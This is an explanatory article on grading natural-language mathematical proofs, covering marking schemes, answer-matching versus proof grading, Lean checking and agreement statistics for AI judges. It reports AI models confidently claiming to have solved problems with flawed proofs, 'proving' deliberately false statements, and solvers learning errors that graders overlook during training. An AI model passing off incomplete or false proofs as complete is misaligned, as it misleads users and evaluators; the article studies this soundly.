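# Grading natural-language mathematical proofs reliably, with human experts and AI judges

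## What is being graded, and by whom

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, starting from definitions and established results. Most proofs are natural-language proofs, written in prose and symbols for a person to read. Proofs can also be written in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every line. Grading a natural-language proof means reading it and giving it a verdict or a score. The solver is the person or AI model that wrote the proof, and the grader is the person or model that grades it.

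Grading takes judgment because a written proof always leaves out part of the argument. Writers skip the steps they expect readers to supply, since spelling out every inference would fill many pages and lose most readers. How much they can skip depends on the reader, and a step that a number theorist fills in without noticing may stop a first-year student. When a solver cites a standard theorem, the grader must decide whether it counts as known in that setting. In a contest, citing a theorem that makes the problem trivial may earn nothing. A solver may also take a route the grader never thought of, in which case comparing the proof with a known solution isn't enough to grade it.

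Some mathematicians and computer scientists think this reading is a large part of what makes something a theorem. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) restate a thesis they first published with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem only after others have read, criticised and generalised it and absorbed it into their own work. The thesis has been contentious ever since, but even a reader who rejects it can accept that a grader does in one or two sittings what a research community does over years.

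### One small theorem, proved well and badly

Take the statement that for every prime number p greater than 3, the number p² − 1 is a multiple of 24. (For p = 5 it is 24, for p = 7 it is 48, for p = 11 it is 120.) A complete proof fits in a paragraph:

> Write p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1). Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and the other is a multiple of 2. Their product is therefore a multiple of 8. Among the three consecutive integers p − 1, p and p + 1, one is a multiple of 3. It is not p, because p is a prime greater than 3, so it is p − 1 or p + 1, and the product is a multiple of 3. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor above 1, any multiple of both is a multiple of 24.

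A hastier solver might leave gaps:

> Write p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1). The factors are consecutive even numbers, so the product is a multiple of 8. One of them is a multiple of 3, because p is not. Hence 24 divides p² − 1.

Everything here is true, and a reader who knows some arithmetic can supply each missing reason in a line. That is not so of the next attempt:

> We can factor p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1). Both factors are even, so the product is a multiple of 4. One of the factors is a multiple of 3, because p is not, and that factor is also even, so the product is a multiple of 6. Since 4 and 6 both divide the product, so does 4 × 6 = 24.

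This argument reads as smoothly as the others and ends at the same true statement, but the last inference is invalid, because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24. Extra detail would not help, since the numbers 2 and 6 have every property that the solver used (both are even and one is a multiple of 3), and their product is only 12. The argument needs the fact that the two factors are *consecutive* even numbers, so one of them must be a multiple of 4.

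The flawed attempt contains a wrong step, meaning a false statement or an inference that does not follow. The hasty one makes true claims without justifying them, but the reader can supply the reasons. An unproved key claim also lacks a reason, but the missing part is the substance of the problem. A solver might write, "It is well known that the square of any prime above 3 leaves remainder 1 on division by 24, so the result follows." The claim is correct but only restates the theorem, so the solver has proved nothing. In a case of poor exposition, a solver might give every reason in the complete proof but jumble their order and use a symbol before defining it. A patient reader could still reassemble a correct argument.

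A missing justification differs from an unproved key claim only in degree, and this is one place where reasonable graders disagree. Nobody would object to the hasty proof in a research paper. But in a first course on divisibility, the exercise may be meant to test whether students can prove that the product of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 8, and a teacher could fairly withhold marks for asserting it without proof.

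Graders can also disagree over a single word. Suppose the hasty solver had written "the factors are even, so the product is a multiple of 8". Taken literally, that step is wrong, since 2 × 6 = 12. A charitable grader notices that the two factors differ by 2, assumes the solver had this in mind, and takes off a point at most. A strict grader fails the proof. Both understand the mathematics, but they disagree about how much credit to give for what the solver probably meant.

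The purpose of the grade matters too. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, discusses faults that an AI model had found in the theorems of recent research papers. He and his colleagues sorted the faults by how much repair each needed: a literal gap where the intent was clear, an error with a simple repair, or a central claim that needed reworking. By this test, the flawed proof above is a minor case, because one new sentence fixes it. An examiner would probably still fail it, because that sentence covers about half of the problem.

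### The scales

The simplest scale is pass or fail. It suits someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a result, but it gives a hasty proof the same grade as either a complete proof or a flawed one.

Competitions use finer scales. Problems are graded from 0 to 7 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and from 0 to 10 in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) adopted the 0 to 7 scale for ProofBench, their collection of AI-written proofs with expert scores, and converted the Putnam grades to match. They did this to follow the contests, and because grading proofs only as "correct" or "incorrect" hides differences in quality that matter when choosing between them.

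Coarse scales fall between the two. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) use four levels for IMO-Bench, a set of tests from Google DeepMind: Correct (7 points), Almost (6), Partial (1) and Incorrect (0). The scale deliberately has no level between "Almost", which means minor errors only, and "Partial", which means mostly incorrect with some relevant results. The human experts could still award any whole number from 0 to 7. For a separate collection of graded proofs, the team converted those numbers into the four labels to reduce the noise of fine scoring. A designer who wants intermediate grades can use six levels, for instance by grading a sound plan with one serious hole separately from a few useful first steps.

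Here are grades that the three proofs might plausibly earn:

| Scale | Complete proof | Hasty proof | Flawed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Pass | Pass, or fail from a strict grader | Fail |
| 0 to 7 | 7 | 6 or 7 | 1 to 3 |
| Four levels | Correct | Correct or Almost | Partial |

To turn points into verdicts, a study has to choose a cut-off, the lowest score that passes as a correct proof. The hasty proof may fail if the cut-off is 7 but passes if it is 6. Studies choose different cut-offs, so a pass rate means little without the cut-off behind it.

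Researchers usually test a grader against the verdict of human experts. A false acceptance occurs when the grader passes a proof that the experts failed, and a false rejection occurs when the grader fails a proof that they passed. Many papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but which term refers to which error varies between papers. A grader that tends to score above the experts is lenient, and one that tends to score below them is harsh.

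### What the grader works from

Few graders have only the proof. They often have a reference solution, which is a known correct proof to compare with. They may have a rubric, which is a set of general rules for what each score means, like the four descriptions in IMO-Bench. They may also have a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the faults that lose them for a particular problem. Published papers often call both of these a "rubric".

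Ma and colleagues print a marking scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not real. A solver earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument that two related polynomials both have a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct. A solver who stops after the counting argument can get at most 3 points, and one whose proof of the last fact is flawed can get at most 5. Graders deduct 1 point for a minor gap. They give no points for working through specific examples or just naming theorems.

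A similar scheme for the theorem about 24 might give 1 point for the factorisation, 3 for showing that 8 divides the product, 2 for showing that 3 does, and 1 for combining the two. The flawed proof would then earn 3 points, for the factorisation and for showing that 3 divides the product. Under the IMO-Bench rubric it would more naturally be graded "Partial", which is worth 1 point. Two graders using different schemes could therefore agree on every line of the mathematics and still report scores of 3 and 1.

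Marking schemes work poorly when a solver takes a different approach from the one they describe. For example, we can also prove that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p above 3 by checking remainders. Such a prime has no factor of 2 or 3, so dividing it by 24 leaves a remainder of 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 or 23. The remainder of p² − 1 depends only on the remainder of p, and squaring each of these eight numbers and subtracting 1 gives 0, 24, 48, 120, 168, 288, 360 and 528, all multiples of 24. This proof is complete, but a grader who looks only for the listed steps would give it almost no points. For this reason, Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the scheme as a detailed guide to the expected solution and to give other valid arguments the credit they deserve. The protocol in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) instead groups each problem's reference solutions by approach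 and has a separate marking scheme for each group. The grader uses the scheme that matches the solver's approach.

The grader in that protocol is an AI judge, a language model instructed to score proofs. Luong and colleagues, for example, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the solver's proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines, all as text, and asked it for a grade. Grayzel (2026) uses much the same materials in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. An AI judge reaches its verdict by reading the proof, not by verifying it as a program like Lean does, and the verdict can be wrong for some of the same reasons as a person's.

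### Who needs the grades

Teachers grade proofs to give marks and to tell students what went wrong, so they care about partial credit. Competition organisers need a ranking, so they need different graders to award the same points for the same work. A journal editor mostly wants to know whether the result holds. Accepting an incorrect proof can do a lot of harm, because other mathematicians may build on the theorem before anybody finds the error.

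AI has added two more groups, evaluators and developers. Evaluators grade proofs to compare systems or track their progress, and Grayzel describes this grading as a recurring cost, since each new system produces new proofs. Developers use the scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. A program can score problems that have short known answers. For proofs, as Ma and colleagues point out, the developer needs a grader who can read the argument, far more often than any panel of experts could manage. Training also magnifies a grader's mistakes, because the solver can learn to make a kind of error that the grader regularly overlooks.

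Until recently, the proofs being graded were mostly answers to contest problems, a page or two long, with official solutions to compare against. Research problems have no official solutions. In early 2026, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level problems, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Ten problems is a manageable number, but on October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced a far larger release of new results from an internal model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that the average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. DeMillo and Lipton put the release at 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems.

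Computer-checked proofs spared readers only some of the work. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. They noted that three proofs were no longer in the collection and that 14 others had needed repairs, which they regard as normal for mathematics at the frontier. For the remaining results, someone still had to read the prose. A specialist may need weeks to referee a single difficult paper, so checking a proof now takes far more effort than writing one. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that human readers will not keep up. Gehrunger is more hopeful about using AI to check proofs as well, and recommends that authors run an AI check before they post a paper, which he says many already do.

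### Correctness and other qualities

Both correct proofs about 24 deserve full marks, but most readers would prefer the factorisation because it shows where the 8 and the 3 come from. The list of remainders proves the theorem but gives hardly any idea why it is true. Mathematicians care a good deal about this difference. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

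Mathematicians acted on that preference after one of OpenAI's October results, a model's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These zeros are hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions, and number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on November 5, 2026, that mathematicians spent weeks afterwards posting ever simpler proofs, often with the help of AI models. Terence Tao called the version by Ben Green of Oxford "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages, though he said that he had been aiming for more elementary methods and that the brevity was a by-product. A grader who scores only correctness would give each of these proofs, if sound, the same mark as the original.

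Most grading studies score only correctness, or correctness and completeness. The top level in IMO-Bench requires a solution that is fully correct, rigorous and complete, and there are no points for insight or elegance. Other qualities need their own scale. *ProofJudge* (2026) evaluates proofs in Lean, after the computer has already settled correctness. Its AI judge scores five further qualities from 1 to 10, including structural clarity and how well the proof uses results already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Fair credit for earlier work is also separate from correctness. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), writing as a committee of physicists, report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's submission passed their tests of the mathematics but did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

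Correctness and clarity can be hard to separate in practice. A clumsy but complete proof should lose no marks on a correctness scale. But if the writing is so unclear that the grader cannot tell which claim the solver is making, or whether a symbol has kept its earlier meaning, there is no definite argument to assess. One grader will work out the most sensible reading and mark that, while another will mark the proof as incomplete because the solver was responsible for making it readable.

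## Deciding what to grade: the final answer, the written proof or a machine-checked proof

Before hiring graders or writing a marking scheme, an evaluator has to decide whether to grade the final answer alone, the written argument, or a formal version of the proof that a computer can check. The choice affects the cost of grading. It also affects the results, because a model that finds most of the right answers can still get less than half marks for its proofs.

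### Matching answers

Final-answer evaluation ignores the argument and compares the last number or expression with the known answer. This still takes a little judgment, because the same answer can be written in different ways. "All real numbers except −4" describes the same set as "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)", but a program that compares text would treat them as different. Luong and colleagues therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade IMO-AnswerBench, their set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. They instructed it to find the final answer in each solution and decide whether it meant the same as the correct one.

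This grader agreed with human markers on 791 of 800 solutions, or 98.9%. It accepted one of the 275 solutions they had marked wrong and rejected 8 of the 525 they had marked right. Mistakes at that rate would lower a model's score by about one percentage point.

The grader does so well because it is given the correct answer and doesn't have to follow the argument. Marking also takes little enough work to repeat. Luong and colleagues averaged most models' scores over eight runs, or 3,200 solutions per model, which is far more than a panel of experts could read.

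In return, the evaluator has to give up most questions that ask for a proof. Luong and colleagues reworded some of their proof questions to have short answers, and tried to make those answers hard to guess. In one problem they replaced the variable n with a specific number to make it harder for a model to spot the pattern from small cases. Every model did worse on the altered problems than on the originals. That drop doesn't measure guessing alone, since the team also paraphrased problems and added distracting details.

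### Right answers with bad proofs

Problem 5 of the 2026 contest's predecessor, the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), has an answer that is easy to guess. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n. The problem asks for every positive integer k such that, for all positive integers n, the sum C(n, 0)ᵏ + C(n, 1)ᵏ + … + C(n, n)ᵏ is a multiple of n + 1. The answer is all even k. A solver might get there like this:

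> For n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2ᵏ + 1, which is a multiple of 3 only when k is even, so k must be even. For k = 2, the sums for n = 1 to 5 are 2, 6, 20, 70 and 252, which are multiples of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The same happens for k = 4. So the answer is all even k.

The first sentence proves that no odd k works. The rest gives only evidence that even values of k work, which is the hard part to prove. A grader who looks only at the final answer would give the solution full marks.

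Another solver might try to supply the missing argument:

> Let k be even. Each C(n, i) leaves a remainder of 1 or −1 on division by n + 1, so its k-th power leaves a remainder of 1. There are n + 1 terms, so the sum is a multiple of n + 1.

The proof is correct when n + 1 is prime. But for n = 5, the term C(5, 2) = 10 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6. The sum for k = 2 is 252, which is still a multiple of 6, but not for the reason the solver gives. A reader could find the false step by trying small cases, but comparing final answers would never expose it.

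Answer-matching can also mark a model wrong when it has found the right answer. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, describe an attempt at this problem in which the model QwQ correctly found that the answer was all even k, but then put only the number 2 in the answer box, on the grounds that the final answer had to be a single integer. They attribute this to a habit from training, where a program usually computes the reward from a boxed answer.

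### How large the gap was in 2025

Petrov and colleagues gave all six USAMO problems to eleven models, starting within hours of the contest's release. Each model attempted each problem four times, which produced 264 solutions. The four graders had each been on their country's IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for it. Two of them independently marked each solution from 0 to 7, using marking schemes they had built from solutions they had verified themselves.

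The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10.3, o3 at 9.1 and o4-mini at 8.0. Most of these points came from the two easiest problems. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2 points, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. On Problem 5, whose answer can be guessed, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. Three of the four best models were released after the contest, so even their scores may be slightly inflated.

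For each failed solution, the graders recorded the first serious fault as one of four types: faulty logic, an unproved or false assumption, a wrong overall strategy, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. On the polynomial problem from the previous section, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking worked out the case with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, then claimed that the result held for every polynomial. Models also dismissed crucial steps as "trivial". They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, although o3 twice said that it could not give a rigorous solution to Problem 2.

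The same generation of models was matching top human contestants in competitions that mark only the answer, such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The USAMO requires written proofs, but its problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the scores alone don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compares answer grading and proof grading on the same solutions. It takes 112 problems from MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent mathematics problems, and keeps only the solutions that ended with the correct answer. Experts then judged whether each one contained a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had about the same final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Harder questions can't explain these drops, because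 the problems and solutions were the same under both standards. And because the drops differ so much between models, subtracting a fixed amount from answer scores can't convert them into proof scores.

Luong and colleagues tested many of the same models on short answers and on proofs, using human experts to mark the proofs:

| Model | Short answers (400 problems) | Basic proofs (30 problems) | Advanced proofs (30 problems) |
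|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The columns use different problems, and the proof scores include partial credit, so the drop from left to right doesn't measure the gap. Gemini Deep Think did better on the basic proofs than on the short answers. Comparing the rows is more informative. DeepSeek R1 and o3 were almost level on answers, yet o3 scored nearly twice as high on basic proofs. Grok 4 was 12 points ahead of o3 on answers but behind it on both sets of proofs.

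### The gap in 2026

By spring 2026, the best models had mostly closed the gap between their proof and final-answer scores in contest mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on MathArena's results, says that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the proofs of USAMO 2026, which an AI jury graded with human review. The same model scored 92.3% on MathArena's final-answer problems, some of which the organisers had chosen because earlier models got them wrong.

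Other models still had a gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on final answers (85.8% to 82.3%) but much lower on USAMO proofs (74.4% to 95.2%). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on answers and 47.0% on proofs. Because a contest has so few problems, *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends using such results to follow the field's progress, not to rank models. Still, differences of 20 points or more make it hard to argue that answer scores can stand in for proof scores.

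Results from the July 2026 IMO were similar, at a higher level. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a Chinese company's model scored a perfect 42, compared with 35 for the best AI systems a year earlier. Anthropic reported the same perfect score for Claude Opus 5. A panel of three AI models passed all 24 of its proofs, four for each problem, and human experts gave full marks to the six they graded. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models and gave a proof 7 points if it was complete and none if an essential step was missing. Even by that standard, Claude Fable 5 solved every problem, but the less capable models failed to solve Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs.

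AI systems still wrote convincing but incomplete proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's entry, a system built on its Nemotron models. The official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold-medal cut-off, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The team's AI verifiers had estimated about 32 because they gave too much credit to the proofs on those two problems.

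Another test on MathArena checks whether models will "prove" false statements. Its designers took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent papers, altered them so that they were false if the originals were true, and asked each model for a proof. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it could not prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. Any proof of a false statement must contain an error, so the graders only had to check whether the model had attempted one. All three models could find the right answer to more than half of the research-level questions on the same platform.

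Reading proofs is the obvious way to catch such errors, but it takes expert time. In June 2026, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* described how AI answers were graded in the First Proof challenge. The organisers paid experts to review the answers over two days at Harvard, whereas reviewing a typical mathematical proof can take half a year or more. The experts passed a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions. Some answers were so close to this threshold that the final scores remained slightly uncertain.

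### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Lean removes that uncertainty for proofs written in its language. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the results already proved. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem holds exactly as written in Lean. Evaluators also check for shortcuts, for example by rejecting a proof that adds an axiom, leaves a placeholder for a missing argument, or changes the statement it was supposed to prove.

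The kernel can't check whether that statement is the intended one. Suppose a person formalises the theorem that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3, but mistakenly adds the condition that p is even. No even number greater than 3 is prime, so the statement covers no numbers. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and would also accept one if the statement had 25 in place of 24.

Writing 12 instead of 24 in the formal statement would be a less obvious slip. The flawed proof of this theorem in the previous section correctly showed that 4 and 6 both divide p² − 1, which is enough to show that 12 does. Lean would therefore accept a formal version of that proof with 12 in the statement, but with 24 it would reject the last step, as a careful human grader should.

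Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, call this problem the autoformalisation gap and designed their system to address it. One language model solves a problem in prose, and another writes a Lean statement that includes the proposed answer. An AI judge compares the statement with the original problem, looking for missing conditions, changed constants and assumptions that make the theorem trivial. Another model tries to write a formal proof only after this check. If Lean rejects the attempt, the AI judge decides whether to repair the Lean code or rework the mathematics. In one example, the first solution gave π⁷ instead of π⁶, and the system corrected it after the formal proof failed.

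Magenta produced Lean-checked solutions to all 93 problems in three answer-based contests and to all six problems of IMO 2026. Leang and colleagues call each result a "soft certificate" because the proof is certain, but a language model judged that the formal statement matches the original problem. They assume recognising a faithful translation is easier than writing one. That is plausible for a contest problem a few lines long, but for a research theorem somebody may also have to check a long chain of new definitions.

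### Should anyone judge the prose?

Brando Miranda's short essay *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (June 2026) argues that grading prose proofs is a waste of effort if Lean can check proofs and a judge is needed only for the statements. The essay responds to QEDBench, a benchmark for AI judges that took more than 1,000 hours of expert time to grade university-level proofs. Miranda praises the work but thinks it measures the wrong thing.

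People turn to AI judges because they can't inspect every line of a long proof. A formal proof removes the need to. This is an argument for doing without judges, but it applies only when a formal proof is available. Grayzel points out that most proofs will still be graded in natural language until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics. Those tools had improved a lot by October 2026, but complete Lean proofs still covered fewer than half of the results in OpenAI's release.

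Miranda's next premise is that formalising the statement is the hard part and proving it is "the tractable end". MathArena's results from spring 2026 suggest that proving is hard too. For its ArXivLean test, a language model translated 41 theorems from recent papers into Lean, and a human expert checked every translation. The models being tested therefore didn't have to formalise the statements themselves. They could also run Lean and search its libraries, but GPT-5.5 proved only 17% of the theorems. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that a single proof might need thousands of lines of code and expects the scores to rise.

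Formal proving has improved quickly. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems in prose, while the best formal model they considered solved under 19% of the larger collection those problems came from. Leang and colleagues cite a 2026 result of 70% for formal systems on that larger collection. Miranda's premise may become true for much of mathematics, but it was premature when the essay appeared.

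Miranda then hands all the hard reasoning to Lean, which checks it "deterministically and for free". A panel of AI judges can agree on a wrong verdict because of shared biases, which Lean's kernel does not have. Checking a formal proof is cheap, but producing one may be expensive. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the cost of some recent formal-proof systems at more than $50 per problem.

A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the grader may need to know whether *this solver's argument* is valid. For example, a Lean proof that 24 divides p² − 1 would not make the flawed proof of it valid. To grade that proof through Lean, somebody would have to translate it step by step without repairing it, and then check that the translation was faithful. Petrov and colleagues raise a different objection, that formal checking can reject a mostly correct argument over a minor error. Teachers and contest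 judges would give such an argument partial credit, but Lean's kernel can only accept or reject it.

The essay concludes that a judge only has to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. In Magenta, Leang and colleagues found their statement judge essential for preventing false certificates, which supports the need for this check. But as long as people want to learn from proofs, judges also need to assess how the proofs are written. The human graders of USAMO 2026 found GPT-5.4's proofs clear and well organised, but found that some of Qwen3.5's were too short and left out important details.

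### Choosing between them

Answer-matching is a sensible way to compare many models, or many versions of one model, if the answers are hard to guess and the problems are hard enough. Both conditions are becoming difficult to meet. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the AIME and on a similar contest, which left little room to distinguish it from its rivals. MathArena's research-level questions were harder, but by July Anthropic had reported a score of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 on the June set. An evaluator who relies on answers should also have experts read a random sample of the solutions with correct answers and report how many contain a valid proof, because the scores alone only measure how well models find answers.

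Graders need to read the argument for teaching, proof contests, research that nobody has formalised, and any claim that a model can reason rigorously. When the problem has a known answer, they can save time by checking the solution's final answer first. A solution with the wrong answer can't be a complete proof, so they need to read it only to give partial credit or to rule out a slip like QwQ's.

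A machine-checked proof is worth the effort when the main question is whether a theorem is true, especially if the argument is too long for people to check reliably or other work will depend on the theorem. Someone who knows the subject should read the formal statement and its definitions before anyone relies on the result. Any published prose version needs to be graded separately, because Lean has checked only the formal proof.

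## Measuring how well graders agree

An evaluator needs to know how far to trust a proof grader. Many statistics can be used to compare a grader's marks with those of experts, and the same marks can look excellent on one statistic and poor on another.

Suppose experts passed 30 of 100 proofs. An AI judge then passed 27 of those 30, but also 14 of the 70 that the experts had failed:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
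|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Experts fail | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

The judge and the experts agree on 27 + 56 = 83 proofs, or 83%, but a grader that failed every proof without reading it would still agree with the experts on 70. In a real sample of 200 contest proofs that Grayzel used to test AI judges, failing every proof would have matched the experts' grades 71.5% of the time.

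Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with what we would expect if both graders kept their pass rates but handed out their verdicts at random. Here the experts pass 30% of proofs and the judge passes 41%. By chance, both would pass a proof with probability 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.123, and both would fail it with probability 0.70 × 0.59 = 0.413. Chance agreement is therefore 53.6%, and

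κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.63.

In other words, the judge achieved 63% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. For the grader that fails everything, observed and chance agreement are both 70%, so kappa is 0. Many papers call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but this judge still disagrees with the experts on about one proof in six.

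The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be wide. On MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that raw agreement of 85% went with a kappa of about 0.48. (Their raw figure leaves out ties, so chance may not explain the whole gap.)

Neither number shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. It accepted 14 of the 70 flawed proofs, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and rejected 3 of the 30 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 10%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) calls a false acceptance a "false negative", while Grayzel calls it a "false positive". The 14 flawed proofs make up 34% of the 41 proofs the judge accepted. Somebody who plans to rely on the proofs it accepts should care more about this 34% than about the 20%.

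Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, which for our judge is (27/30 + 56/70) / 2 = 85%. A judge that fails every proof scores 50%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that this is the right measure for choosing a judge to compare models. If a fraction x of a solver's proofs are correct, our judge will pass 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) of them. The gap between two solvers is therefore multiplied by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so solvers that are really 10 points apart will look 7 points apart. This factor is always twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the true difference. An evaluator can also reverse the calculation to estimate x from the judge's pass rate. Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, so it would not suit a journal editor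 who fears false acceptances far more than false rejections.

### Scores in points

On a 0 to 7 scale, the size of a disagreement matters too. Here are scores for five proofs:

| | Proof A | Proof B | Proof C | Proof D | Proof E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference (d) | 0 | −1 | +3 | 0 | +1 |

In the formulas below, x is the experts' score, y is the judge's, d is y − x, and a bar marks an average.

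| Measure | What it measures | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often the scores are identical | Share of proofs with d = 0 | 40% |
| Within-one-point agreement | How often the scores are close | Share of proofs with d = −1, 0 or 1 | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of a miss | Average of d, ignoring its sign | 1.0 |
| Signed bias | Leniency (+) or harshness (−) | Average of d, keeping its sign | +0.6 |
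| Weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with larger misses counting more | 1 − (average d²) / (average d² expected by chance) | 0.85 |
| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variation in scores comes from the proofs | Variance between proofs / (variance between proofs + variance between graders + leftover variance) | 0.87 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the scores follow a straight line | Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²) | 0.87 |
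| Spearman rank correlation | Whether both graders put the proofs in the same order | Pearson correlation of the ranks | 0.87 |
| Kendall's tau | The same, counted over pairs of proofs | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs, adjusted for ties | 0.74 |

Under within-one-point agreement, the judge's score for Proof B counts as a success. But if the cut-off for a pass is 6, the judge has failed a proof that the experts passed. Studies that use the scores to pass or fail proofs should therefore also report error rates at the cut-off.

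Signed bias should be reported with mean absolute error, because grades that are too high and too low cancel out in it. A large bias still shows whether a grader tends to be generous or harsh. In 400 of Grayzel's gradings, Gemma-4-31B averaged 0.51 points above the experts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.79 points below them.

Ordinary kappa counts a 6 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 7 against a 0, and for these five proofs it is only 0.29. The weighted kappa in the table squares each difference, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The average squared difference is 11/5 = 2.2. Pairing every expert score with every judge score gives the average expected by chance, 14.2. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 2.2/14.2 ≈ 0.85. Some studies weight by the absolute difference instead of its square and get other values, so a paper has to state its weights.

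The intraclass correlation has two common versions. The table uses "absolute agreement", which counts a difference in leniency between graders as an error. The "consistency" version ignores that difference, so its value can be much higher.

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out that the three correlations are always equal for pass-or-fail verdicts. Reporting more than one of them on such data therefore adds no information. For our 100 proofs, all three are 0.65.

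### Panels and repeated runs

Kappa compares two graders. For a larger panel, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Alpha works with any number of graders, even if some grades are missing, and can give more weight to larger differences in points. With two graders it is usually close to kappa. In our example the observed disagreement is 0.17 and the expected disagreement is 0.46, so alpha is also about 0.63.

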